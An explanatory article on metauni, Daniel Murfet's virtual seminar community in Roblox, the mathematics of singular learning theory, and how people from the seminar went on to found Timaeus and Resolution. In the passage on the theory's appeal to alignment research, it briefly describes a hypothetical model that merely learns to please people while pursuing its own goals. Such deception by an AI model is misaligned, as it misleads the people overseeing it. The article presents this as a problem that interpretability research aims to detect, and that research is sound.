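# metauni: Daniel Murfet's virtual seminars and the singular learning theory community

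## Daniel Murfet and the theory his seminar studied

metauni is an online community of scholars that has met since January 2021 inside Roblox, a game platform, and organises itself on the chat service Discord. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, know it mainly for one seminar, on singular learning theory (SLT). The theory uses algebraic geometry to explain how statistical models learn, neural networks among them. People from the seminar later helped to start Timaeus and Resolution, two nonprofits that apply the theory to alignment.

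### Murfet's route to Watanabe

Daniel Murfet, who founded metauni with a few collaborators while at the University of Melbourne, is an algebraic geometer. He studies the shapes defined by polynomial equations, usually in many dimensions. He wrote his doctorate under Amnon Neeman. The papers that the mathematics wiki nLab lists under his name connect geometry to mathematical physics and to linear logic, a logic that tracks how often a proof uses each assumption, and neither they nor his doctorate were in statistics.

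In May 2024, Murfet told Daniel Filan how he came to the theory, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Friends from his time as a postdoctoral researcher at UCLA had drawn his attention to deep learning when it took off around 2012 to 2014, and for some years he followed it as an interested outsider. Then he began to suspect "some deep scientific content" in what had looked like engineering, because of two things: AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and an early paper on scaling laws by Hestness and colleagues, which found that a network's error falls in a regular way as its training data grow. He looked for a way to study deep learning with the mathematics he already knew. He opened Sumio Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, decided that its central claim could not possibly be true,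 and put it away, but he went back to it some time later.

Murfet said on The Cognitive Revolution's 2025 podcast *Embryology of AI* that he took up SLT a few years before he began to think about AI safety. (The transcript prints the end of that answer under the name of Jesse Hoogland, his colleague at Timaeus.) He also told Filan that when an alignment researcher first asked him whether the theory could help, he said he didn't think so. His website, The Rising Sea, lists a preprint called *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* from October 2020, three months before metauni began, which fits his account.

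Watanabe, now professor emeritus at the Institute of Science Tokyo, had by then been developing the theory for about twenty years. Neural networks were one of his original reasons for developing it, though the best ones were then tiny by present standards. His two textbooks are known by the colours of their covers, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* as "the grey book" and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* as "the green book", according to the topic page *Singular Learning Theory* on the forum LessWrong. Murfet recalls that when he started reading, the whole field consisted of Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, most of them in Japan.

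### What makes a model singular

A statistical model is a family of possible descriptions of some data. Its parameters are adjustable numbers whose values specify one member of the family. A straight line, for example, has two parameters, a slope and an intercept. A list of values for all the parameters is a point w in parameter space. A neural network is a model of the same kind with millions or billions of parameters.

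For every w, the model assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. The loss Lₙ(w) measures how badly w fits n observed data points. It is the average, over those points, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed output. The population loss L(w) is the same average taken over everything the data source could produce. The loss landscape is the surface whose height above each point w of parameter space is L(w).

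Bayesian statistics spreads probability over all the parameters w instead of picking a single best one. It starts with a prior φ(w), which represents belief before any data arrive. It then multiplies φ(w) by the probability that w gave to the data, which equals e to the power −nLₙ(w), and rescales the result to total one, giving the posterior. In SLT, "learning" means the change in this posterior as n grows.

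Classical theorems about that movement assume a regular model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in defining a regular model by two conditions. Different parameters must give different probability distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to a small change in w, must be positive definite, meaning that the distribution responds to a change in any direction. A model that fails either condition is singular. In a regular model, the landscape near the best parameter is a quadratic bowl, and the posterior shrinks towards the bottom as a bell curve.

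Neural networks break both. Many of them use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function unchanged, so one function corresponds to a whole curve of parameters. Murfet considers this degeneracy boring because it is present everywhere in the landscape. The interesting kind varies from place to place. For instance, if a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without effect. Filan described parameters that one can change in either of two ways but not both at once, and Murfet replied that "symmetry" is too weak a word for this. Different solutions to the same problem have different amounts and kinds of degeneracy, and SLT is about how those differences affect the posterior.

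### Measuring degeneracy on a square

Two small models, each with two parameters, show the effect. The first predicts y from two unrelated inputs, as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The second has a single input and two weights in a chain, and predicts w₁w₂x. It is about the smallest model that could be called a deep network. Suppose y is pure noise, independent of the inputs, and let K(w) be the population loss at w minus its minimum. With Gaussian noise and inputs on a common scale, K is w₁² + w₂² for the first model and w₁²w₂² for the second, up to a constant factor.

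If both weights run from 0 to 1, parameter space is the unit square, and we can measure how much of it comes within a small tolerance ε of perfect, meaning K < ε. For the first model, this region is a quarter of a disc with radius √ε, so its area is πε/4. For the second, K < ε means w₁w₂ < √ε. When w₁ is below √ε, every w₂ qualifies, which gives a strip of area √ε. When w₁ is larger, w₂ has to stay below √ε/w₁, and integrating this bound over w₁ from √ε to 1 adds ½√ε log(1/ε), where log is the natural logarithm. The total area is √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

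| Tolerance ε | Area where w₁² + w₂² < ε | Area where w₁²w₂² < ε | Second area ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.33 | about 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.056 | about 710 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000008 | 0.0079 | about 10,000 |

Watanabe found the general pattern behind such counts. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearly perfect parameters behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The first model has λ = 1 and m = 1. The second has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, with the extra logarithm coming from the corner where its two edges of perfect parameters (w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0) meet.

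In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, so the first model has the value its parameter count would suggest, and the second, with just as many parameters, has half that. λ can be lower still, and Lau and colleagues give the example of w₁²w₂⁴, where λ = 1/4. They also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the good region when the tolerance halves. When λ is low, a rough specification of the weights is enough, and in this sense λ measures effective complexity. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is λ measured around one parameter setting instead of over the whole space.

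### The free energy formula

The quantity that links this geometry to the posterior is the free energy. For any region of parameter space, add up φ(w) · e^(−nLₙ(w)) over the region and take minus the logarithm of the total. A region with low free energy holds a large share of the posterior. For large n, Watanabe's formula is

Fₙ ≈ n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Here Fₙ is the free energy of the region after n data points, w₀ is the parameter with the lowest population loss in the region, and Lₙ(w₀) is the loss of that parameter on the data. λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity at w₀. If several parameters tie for the lowest loss, w₀ is the most degenerate of them.

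The last two terms can be derived by a rough argument. The factor e^(−nK) is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it. The sum is therefore roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and the negative logarithm of that volume gives the two terms. The rigorous proof is harder because Lₙ depends on a random sample and fluctuates around L.

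The first term measures accuracy and the second is a penalty for complexity. With 10,000 data points, the two small models above fit equally well, but the penalty is about 9.2 for the first and about 2.4 for the second. In a regular model the penalty becomes (d/2) log n, which gives the Bayesian information criterion that statisticians have long used to choose between models. According to *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland's introduction to SLT, this criterion is wrong for nearly every model that people in machine learning care about. As *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) recounts, Watanabe showed that the average error of Bayesian predictions on new data exceeds its minimum by about λ/n, with the same λ as in the penalty.

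### A phase transition, worked out

The formula applies to each region of the landscape separately, and this leads to the prediction that Murfet regards as the main thing to know about SLT. Take two regions, A and B. A is simple, with λ = 2. B is more complex, with λ = 5, but its best parameter has a loss lower by 0.01. In Murfet's favourite illustration, where the loss near a minimum is a sum of squares and λ is half the number of squares, A would use four squares and B ten. Let m = 1 in both. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

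Fₙ(A) − Fₙ(B) ≈ 0.01 n − 3 log n

B has the lower free energy when this is positive, which requires n/log n to exceed 3/0.01 = 300, or n to exceed about 2,300. In general, the threshold for n/log n is the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss.

The switch from A to B, a Bayesian phase transition, is fast. At 1,000 data points the formula gives A about 45,000 times as much posterior probability as B. At 2,000 the ratio is down to 16, and by 3,000 B leads by a factor of nearly 400. The regions themselves stay the same, but the accuracy term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n. B must therefore overtake A eventually, but until then the less accurate region has more posterior probability. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* (Carroll, 2023) uses the same trade-off to explain how a less accurate region can win when data are limited. Carroll wrote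 his 2021 master's thesis on phase transitions in neural networks, and Murfet's website lists it among his students' work.

The figure of 2,300 is only approximate, because the formula drops terms that do not grow with n, including one that comes from the prior. If the prior gave B a twentieth of the weight it gave A, the crossing would move to about 2,700. Chance variation in the sample would also shift it. Murfet told Filan that the constant term was large enough to matter in the small networks his group had studied, and that unknown lower-order terms could in principle prevent the predicted transitions.

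Increasing this n is also different from training a network. Gradient descent adjusts a single parameter setting step by step to reduce the loss, and a sudden change along the way is a dynamical transition. A Bayesian phase transition is a change in where the posterior concentrates as data accumulate. Murfet calls the connection between the two a guess that no theorem supports and that experiments have to test.

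### Why resolution of singularities enters

The function w₁²w₂² was easy to handle because it is a product of powers. The loss of a real network is not, and its set of best parameters can cross itself or come to a sharp point in thousands of dimensions. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, published in 1964, handles such cases. For any K that is analytic (roughly, one that a power series describes near each point), there is a change of coordinates that turns K, locally, into a product of powers times a factor that never vanishes. The coefficient then follows from the exponents. For example, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns w₁² + w₂² into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies small areas by u. The rule is to add one to the exponent in the area factor and divide by the exponent in K, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the same value as the quarter-disc gave. For w₁²w₂² there is no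 area factor, so each coordinate gives (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. λ is the smallest of these values, and m = 2 because two coordinates tie for it. Watanabe was the first to bring Hironaka's theorem into statistics. Murfet remembers that, in the literature, working out one model's coefficient by hand was roughly one PhD student's project.

The theory appeals to alignment researchers because it might detect differences that tests of behaviour miss. Two settings of a network's weights may give the same answers on all the data anyone has checked, yet compute them in different ways that could lead to different answers on unfamiliar inputs. The introduction to the Cognitive Revolution episode describes a worrying example, in which one model is well-disposed and another has merely learned to please people while pursuing its own goals. If the two solutions differ in degeneracy, the landscape around the weights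 contains information that the answers do not, and a jump in λ might mark when a network switched from one kind of solution to another. But λ is a single number that can show only that two solutions differ in complexity, so identifying what either one computes requires some other way of looking inside the network.

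## How metauni worked and what its seminars covered

Singular learning theory was one of twelve seminars listed on metauni's homepage. The earliest entries in the community's chronology are about chat software, slides and music. The seminar list and the chronology both come from a copy of the homepage on another site.

### Two years of building

Murfet and his collaborators founded metauni on 11 January 2021 and held their first public event eleven days later. In between, they connected Roblox to Discord, added teleports, and built a slide system that let each listener open the presenter's current slide full screen.

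The homepage credits eight people with the software: Daniel Murfet, Lucas Cantor, James Clift, Billy Snikkers, AstroCode, BenSBk, jaipack17 and phoebe. MUMS, a student mathematics and statistics society at Melbourne that had its own room in the virtual world, names the world's creators as Murfet, Billy Price, Clift and Cantor. The homepage also lists Billy Price, as a co-organiser of the coding seminar. Cantor supplied much of the world's music.

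Clift had shared whiteboards working by 1 February. People who joined a server late could not see what was already on the boards until he fixed this on 17 February. The next day Snikkers added controls for removing people and for deciding who could write. Clift added a replay feature for the boards in May, and what metauni called "talking boards" debuted on 16 July.

metauni gained much of what set it apart from a video call within a few weeks at the end of 2021. Snikkers published the whiteboard code as open source on 9 December. metauni added private servers on the 18th, boards that saved their contents on the 23rd, and a sound and recording system on the 27th. Roblox (2021) had opened spatial voice, in which sound depends on where people stand, to invited members in September. metauni moved its events to it on 8 January 2022.

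Later entries cover more experimental work. The first lecture in virtual reality took place on 7 July 2022, and in September Snikkers wrote code to replay one. metauni began using GPT, OpenAI's language model, in seminars on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three GPT-based characters called Youtwice, Shoal and Ginger appeared in the world on 4 January 2023. The last entry is for a festival on 12 January 2023.

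### Attending a talk

Getting in took some effort, especially early on. In MUMS's *A-math-zing Race*, held on 12 March 2021, teams of three went around a virtual campus solving challenges. Entrants needed Roblox and Discord accounts, which they linked by typing a command in a Discord channel. They then opened the Roblox world and separately joined a Discord voice channel to talk. The society held two technical-support sessions on Zoom beforehand and suggested a VPN to anyone overseas who could not open the Roblox site. Later, the homepage had a "Join now" button beside many of its seminars, which worked for anyone already logged into Roblox.

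Visitors steered an avatar across the landscape to the boards where the talk was taking place. While voice ran through Discord, everyone in a channel heard everyone else at the same volume, as in a video call. Under the newer system, according to Roblox's *Spatial Voice*, a person's voice grows louder as you approach and softer as you move away. So two people at the back could talk quietly without a host opening a separate room for them. At that stage Roblox offered the feature only in places that held up to 30 users, which would have limited the size of a lecture but was no obstacle to a small seminar.

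Several people can draw on a metauni board at the same time, and a speaker who fills one can walk on to the next while the first stays in view. During a seminar, a listener who had missed a definition could go back to an earlier board and read it while the speaker carried on, whereas in a video call the presenter usually decides what everyone looks at.

When volume depends on distance, a speaker's voice fades as listeners walk away. metauni's *Orb system* describes software that solved this problem. An orb is an object in the world that follows a speaker from board to board. Anyone can attach to it as a listener and hear whatever reaches the orb, however far they wander. The documentation gives the example of two people who drift off during a talk, notice each other, switch off the lecture, start chatting about a giant knot and decide to climb it.

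metauni also changed the point from which people hear. In Roblox the default is the position of the user's camera, which need not be where the avatar is standing. With the orb system installed, sound reaches the user at the avatar's head. That fits another of the designers' principles, that people should be able to tell who is listening to them: with the default setting, a user could overhear a conversation from a spot where nobody appeared to be.

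The same orb also recorded the seminars. When it stopped in front of a board, it turned to face the board, and a camera filmed from the orb's position. The system framed the board automatically, so neither the speaker nor a helper had to operate a camera. The videos went to YouTube.

A group could return to a board the week after a talk and find its work still there. metauni's *metaboard* explains that a board with its own identification number saves its contents to Roblox's storage, by default every 30 seconds. From December 2022, people could also open a board in a web browser by entering a key. When a server shuts down, Roblox allows 30 seconds to save whatever remains unsaved, and a full board can take about 1.2 seconds. The developers assumed that 20 of those seconds would be usable, which is enough for 16 boards. Two servers writing to the same board could also corrupt it, so the developers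 recommended persistent boards only for private servers. That may be why private servers came out five days before persistent boards.

According to the documentation, metauni was set up this way because speakers do better when they can see an audience and some people think better while walking. It was also meant to make informal conversation easy to start, and to make recording easy because most talks are lost. The homepage opens with a passage from the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck that praises innocence and absorption in "child's play". metauni does not seem to have measured whether its talks were any better attended, better understood or more sociable than the same talks would have been on Zoom.

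### The range of seminars

Besides singular learning theory, the homepage lists eleven seminars:

| Seminar | Organisers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Euclid | Daniel Murfet, Ken Chan | Euclid's *Elements*, at Book 5 when last listed |
| Foundations | Billy Snikkers, Will Troiani | What mathematical objects are, and the languages that describe them |
| Shadows of Computation | Billy Snikkers, Will Troiani | Computation seen through category theory, an abstract theory of mathematical structure |
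| Physics | Rohan Hitchcock | Statistical mechanics for people with a mathematical background |
| Neuro | Tom Burns | Neuroscience for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models |
| AI Safety | Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Reading group on technical and philosophical papers |
| Hijax | Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | JAX, a programming library for deep learning |
| Cryptography | Eleanor McMurtry | Proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement |
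| Disruption | Adam Dorr | How new technologies displace old ones |
| Code | AstroCode, Billy Price | Programming, much of it in Roblox |
| Anything At All | Various | Open to any topic |

Some of the time slots overlap, so the list probably combines seminars from different periods. Still, the seminars on Euclid and zero-knowledge proofs make it unlikely that metauni was founded to work on AI alignment. Murfet's own account supports this. He told Filan that he had read widely in Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote decades ago about the difficulty of controlling machines. He thought the problem serious but not pressing, "because AI didn't work", and he followed the later literature as an outsider. He said that Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student, probably cared most about alignment among the people around him and was the one he discussed it with most.

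The two of them started the AI safety reading group in June 2022, almost a year and a half after metauni's founding, and ran it every week until February 2024. Farrugia-Roberts reports in *AI Safety Reading Group at metauni* that three to five people attended each week, with occasional guest presenters. Volunteers ran it without funding, and it raised $815 in donations after it closed. No comparable attendance figure seems to exist for any other metauni seminar, and the one on SLT may have been larger or smaller.

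### The SLT seminar

metauni's chronology leaves out the first meeting of the SLT seminar. A partial programme can be put together from a third-party video site that lists metauni's *Singular Learning Theory* recordings by number, title and length. Session 20 has "late 2022" in its title. At one session a week, the series must have begun by about August 2022, and it began earlier if the group took breaks.

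The main texts were Watanabe's two books. The LessWrong page *Singular Learning Theory* reproduces the seminar's reading list, which adds Shaowei Lin's 2011 doctoral thesis on evaluating the integrals of Bayesian statistics, the 2020 preprint by Murfet and his co-authors, and four master's theses from 2021 and 2022, including those by Farrugia-Roberts and Liam Carroll. A newcomer would have needed this additional reading. *Learn about SLT*, a guide from Timaeus, warns that Watanabe's grey book covers several fields of mathematics quickly before the main proofs in its sixth chapter.

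The seminar seems to have reached those proofs indirectly. The first session was on the question "What is learning?", and the next two covered the Fisher information matrix, singular models and the Bayesian posterior. After that, the titles alternate between two subjects. Sessions 5, 7 and 10 deal with the density of states, the free energy and the partition function. The density of states measures how much of parameter space lies at each level of loss, and the free energy is the negative logarithm of the partition function. So these sessions would have covered the rigorous version of the argument from the volume V(ε) to the penalty λ log n.

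Sessions 4 and 8 belong to a series called "From analytic to algebraic", which is also the title of Spencer Wong's master's thesis on two-layer networks. Session 6 introduces Gröbner bases, a standard tool for calculating with systems of polynomial equations. Presumably the aim was to replace the analytic functions in Watanabe's theorems with polynomials, which are much easier to compute with.

The first ten recordings last nearly eleven hours in total. The group did not reach what it called *Singular Learning Theory*'s "main theorem 1" and "main theorem 2" until sessions 12 and 13, each of which ran longer than any of the first ten.

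The programme then covered a wider range of topics. Farrugia-Roberts spoke in session 14 about the complexity of rank estimation. Session 16 introduced the geometry of networks built from tanh units, which use a smooth S-shaped function in place of ReLU. Two sessions on information theory followed, one on entropy and one on the Kraft–McMillan theorem, which limits how short the words of an unambiguous code can be.

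Around the end of 2022, the group turned to the behaviour of large models in its *Singular Learning Theory* seminar. Session 20 reviewed scaling laws, session 21 covered in-context learning (a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights), and session 22 was a discussion of open problems. The group then returned to geometry with Newton diagrams, which can sometimes give λ directly from the exponents in a polynomial, and jet schemes, which are used to study a singular point by looking at small pieces of curve through it. Farrugia-Roberts presented his thesis on degeneracy in neural networks in at least three parts, the third of which lasted more than two hours.

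The later *Singular Learning Theory* titles include more on in-context learning, one on solid state physics and, at number 37, "SLT and alignment pt 1". Alignment may have come up earlier, since 17 of the first 47 titles are missing, but it appears in none of the other 29 known titles. The highest-numbered title, 47, is on singular learning theory and phase transitions in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, like the two-weight model w₁w₂x.

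The titles reveal more about the seminar's topics than its participants, and the only speaker they name is Farrugia-Roberts. The homepage lists Murfet as organiser, but the other speakers, the attendance and any written notes remain unknown. The video site gives play counts for four recordings, ranging from 50 to 135, but doesn't date them or make clear whether they are YouTube's own figures. Even if they are, they measure video playbacks rather than how many people attended live.

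### Since May 2025

The homepage's latest schedule, for 8 May 2025, lists one event, the SLT seminar, from 16:00 to 17:30 with Murfet as organiser. Every other seminar is listed under "What's off" or "On hiatus". The AI safety group, listed as off, had stopped more than a year before.

The date alone is weak evidence that the seminar met that day, because metauni had automated its schedule in 2022 and the page still gave times in daylight-saving time a month after Melbourne had put its clocks back. There is also no clear evidence that the seminar has met since. A copy of Timaeus's news page lists two recordings from an "SLT Seminar" in mid-2025, one by Jesse Hoogland on AI safety and one by Murfet on programs as singularities. These may well belong to a different group, because the page introduces Murfet as a speaker "from Timaeus" who "tells us" about his work, which would be an odd way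 to present the organiser of the series. A mailing list called *Singular Learning Theory Seminar* serves a weekly meeting of graduate students, faculty and guests from industry, but its description is undated and does not mention metauni or Roblox.

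## From the seminar to Timaeus and Resolution

By May 2025, when metauni's homepage last listed the SLT seminar, Murfet had left the University of Melbourne to work at Timaeus, the nonprofit he had helped to start in 2023. Many of the people involved with Timaeus had also been involved with metauni, but most of them had studied or worked at Melbourne too and could have learned the theory there, so the overlap doesn't show that the seminars built the community. The people who came from elsewhere are a better test of the seminars' influence.

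### How the alignment question reached Murfet

Filan asked Murfet how an obscure mathematical theory had become what everyone in AI safety was talking about in 2023. Much of Murfet's answer was about an email from Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics, who wanted to know what SLT could contribute to alignment. Murfet overlooked the first message, but Gietelink Oldenziel persisted. Murfet's first answer was no, partly because the alignment research he found easiest to follow, by the theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, seemed far from statistics.

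Murfet changed his mind as he read more about alignment, when he already expected AI to keep improving. He also had a personal reason. He had done mathematics believing that he was contributing to a collective human effort, and that without him a given result might take decades longer to appear. He found this harder to believe once he expected machines to do the same work in seconds for "$.05 of electricity". By mid-2023 he had sketched how the stages of learning might reveal how structure forms in a network, much as biologists understand an animal by following its embryo. Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students helped turn the sketch into developmental interpretability.

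Murfet did not mention metauni in that answer, but he credited his conversations with Farrugia-Roberts, with whom he ran metauni's AI safety reading group. Farrugia-Roberts believes that the group had a "pretty sizable impact" on his own career, and probably on Murfet's, and that it helped "our local community orient towards the field". He wrote this while applying for retrospective funding, so he had a reason to stress the benefits, and he himself appears to have given $401 of the $815 raised. Still, the dates are consistent with his account, since the group began a year before Murfet's sketch.

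The SLT seminar is less likely to have turned Murfet towards alignment. Its session on "SLT and alignment" took place around the second quarter of 2023, if the seminar kept meeting weekly after late 2022. Murfet and Gietelink Oldenziel were probably in touch by then, since Hoogland had thanked them both for comments on a post early that year. This evidence suggests that metauni's small reading group did more than its main seminar to interest Murfet in alignment, and that he got the specific question from an outsider's email.

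### The explainers of early 2023

Hoogland's testimony is the best evidence for the SLT seminar's influence. He had a master's degree in theoretical physics from Amsterdam and had co-founded a health-technology company before moving into AI safety. In the winter of 2022–23 he took part in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced researchers. Evan Hubinger mentored him, and he wrote *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* during the programme.

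In that post Hoogland called himself "deeply indebted" to Carroll's thesis and to metauni's seminars and notes. He took some of his list of the theory's limitations from metauni, along with the passage by Murfet that ends the post. In the references, he urged readers to watch the lectures in Roblox. Hoogland had not studied at Melbourne, and he wrote this months before Timaeus existed, so there was no account of its origins to defend. But he did not explain how he first came across SLT, and he named Carroll's thesis before metauni.

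He dated the metauni lectures 2021–2023, so the SLT seminar may have started well before August 2022. But he may equally have taken the start date from the year metauni was founded.

LessWrong's topic page *Singular Learning Theory* had the seminar's reading list above a set of introductory posts, including Hoogland's. Readers could therefore start with the texts the seminar had chosen without joining it on Roblox.

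Carroll began in Melbourne, where he finished his thesis under Murfet in October 2021. According to his website, *Liam Carroll*, he then spent 2022/23 as a lead guide on the Overland Track, a six-day walk in Tasmania. A grant from the Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, paid for his return to the subject. He wrote a sequence of LessWrong posts that requires no algebraic geometry, beginning with *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023). The four main posts came out between 16 and 24 June 2023, and Carroll thanked Murfet as his "supervisor and editor-in-chief".

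Carroll knew of only two research groups working on SLT, Watanabe's in Tokyo and the Melbourne Deep Learning Group. He described the Melbourne group as Murfet's and said it ran the weekly seminar on metauni. For a Melbourne student, then, the seminar was part of the research group's work, which makes it hard to separate what each contributed.

### The summit of June 2023

Carroll had timed his posts for a two-week summit on SLT and alignment. Lin (2023) announced in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* that it would run from 19 June to 1 July, with free registration. The first week had tutorials streamed from the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, and the second had research talks in Berkeley. Watanabe gave the keynote. By Carroll's count, the summit produced more than 20 hours of lectures.

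Filan took a week off to attend the lectures. He had first heard of the theory from Hoogland at an effective altruism conference, then from several other people. He did not mention metauni either. Shaowei Lin, whose 2011 thesis was on the seminar's reading list, also came to SLT separately.

On 12 July 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden published the research programme in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They wrote that it had grown out of a meeting of the SLT and alignment communities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the computations inside a network, usually study the network after training. The four proposed to follow it through training and look for the transitions in which its internal structures form. If this worked, people using other tools could learn from it when and where to look. Ideally, developers could halt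 a training run as a dangerous capability began to form. The four set aside the first six months to check whether they could find and analyse such transitions at all.

That post received 194 points on LessWrong, where votes are weighted. Neither this score nor the seminar recordings' modest play counts equals the number of people reached, but the theory almost certainly reached more alignment researchers through LessWrong than through Roblox.

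### Timaeus and its collaborators

Timaeus was announced in October 2023, after about four months of planning. Hoogland was executive director, and Murfet was research director while keeping his post at Melbourne. Van Wingerden, who had the same Amsterdam degree as Hoogland and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, ran operations and finances. Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach.

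The money was a $142,000 grant through Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. Hubinger, one of the four people who led the grant, also became an adviser. The founders said they could use another $500,000 and hoped to raise between $1 million and $5 million in 2024 if the research went well.

Of the four founders, only Murfet appears among the seminar organisers on metauni's homepage. Of the thirteen friends and collaborators Timaeus listed, four had organised metauni seminars and at least eight had studied or worked at the University of Melbourne. Three of the four organisers were among those eight, and the fourth was Tom Burns, a neuroscientist then at Brown University.

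Metauni's homepage lists eleven organisers across all its seminars, and five of them, including Murfet, appear in Timaeus's announcement. The other six include the organisers of the seminars on coding, cryptography and technological disruption. Five of eleven is a high proportion for a community whose interests also included Euclid, but five people are too few to show whether metauni changed their direction or merely attracted people Murfet already knew.

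### Where five of them went

The four organisers appear in later papers and programmes, as does Edmund Lau, a Melbourne doctoral student who became important to the research.

| Person | Known part in metauni | Tie to Melbourne | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Organised AI Safety and Hijax; spoke in the SLT seminar | Murfet's master's student | Contractor for Timaeus; co-author of its papers |
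| Tom Burns | Organised Neuro; gave talks | None known | Listed as a Timaeus collaborator in 2023 |
| Rohan Hitchcock | Organised Physics | Doctoral student | Co-author with Hoogland, 2025 |
| Will Troiani | Co-organised Foundations and Shadows of Computation | Doctoral student, jointly with a Paris university | Co-author with Murfet, 2025 |
| Edmund Lau | None known | Doctoral student | Lead author on the local learning coefficient; UK AI Security Institute |

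Burns is the strongest candidate for someone whom metauni itself brought in. He commented on Farrugia-Roberts's funding page that he had attended metauni and given talks there, and he donated $250. But his seminar was on neuroscience, how he found metauni is unknown, and being listed as a collaborator is only a weak link to the later research.

Farrugia-Roberts has the longest record of later work. Carroll lists him as an author of *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), with Hoogland, George Wang, Susan Wei, Murfet and Carroll himself. Shallow Review's list of research papers, *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, includes another that he wrote with Carroll, Hoogland and Murfet. He could have met Hoogland without metauni, since both had been research assistants in David Krueger's AI safety lab. After moving to Oxford for a doctorate, he started a new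 AI safety reading group with students there, which is the clearest case of someone from metauni taking its way of working elsewhere.

Hitchcock and Troiani also moved from organising seminars to writing papers. Hitchcock and Hoogland wrote *From Global to Local*, which Timaeus lists among its publications. Troiani and Murfet wrote *Programs as Singularities*, which combines singularity theory and the logic of computation. Murfet had worked on that logic for years before metauni, so an ordinary academic collaboration could explain Troiani's move just as well as the seminars.

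Few people did more than Lau to make SLT usable on real networks, but he appears neither among metauni's organisers nor in the known recording titles. These records are incomplete, so he may still have attended every week.

### From a tenured post to Resolution

In early 2025 Murfet gave up his academic career to direct research at Timaeus, he writes in *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile for MATS, the programme Hoogland had once attended. The Cognitive Revolution describes the job he left as a tenured professorship. By then he had already been Timaeus's research director for more than a year.

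Murfet returned to a university setting that November. From 3 November to 12 December 2025, he, Wei and the mathematician Geordie Williamson ran a programme on the mathematics of AI safety, which the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'* records talk by talk. Six of Timaeus's thirteen collaborators from 2023 gave talks: Wei, Lau, Hitchcock, Troiani, Carroll and Simon Pepin Lehalleur, a mathematician from Amsterdam. Kosoy, whose work had once seemed to Murfet far from his own, gave seven. Other speakers came from quite different traditions, including Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and Marcus Hutter, known for a mathematical theory of universal AI.

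By then Lau was working at the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to the Sydney programme, he had played a leading role there in calling for research on learning theory through the £30 million Alignment Project. In June 2026, several members of the institute's Alignment Team, which ran the project, joined people from Timaeus to launch Resolution, initially called Sequent. The founders cited their experience of working together as one of the main reasons for joining forces. Lau wrote papers with Timaeus while at the institute, so he may have helped connect the two, but the founders did not mention him.

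Resolution named seven founders. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the organisation, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from his Alignment Team. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Resolution hopes to cover several areas, including SLT and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. The founders want AI to do much of the research and expect to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

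In July, Resolution announced a grant of $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The base alone is about 760 times what Timaeus received through Manifund, but the difference does not measure what grew out of metauni, because much of Resolution's leadership came from the Alignment Team and the case for funding rested heavily on the recent ability of AI systems to do mathematics and run experiments.

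Anyone could attend metauni, and several of its organisers were still students. Resolution's founders, by contrast, do not currently plan to hire or train people who need substantial mentoring, and they acknowledge that this could leave such researchers with fewer opportunities.

### Other explanations for the growth

Of the other causes, the Melbourne research group is the hardest to separate from the seminars. Wei, a statistician, was first author of *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, which six researchers posted before metauni existed. Wei later co-wrote the 2024 paper and co-organised the Sydney programme, but has no known role in metauni. Carroll and another student, Tom Waring, had finished theses related to SLT by October 2021, possibly before the seminar's first numbered session. So much of the expertise was already at the university. The seminar added a way for people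 outside Melbourne to learn from that expertise, though Hoogland is the only outsider who clearly described doing so.

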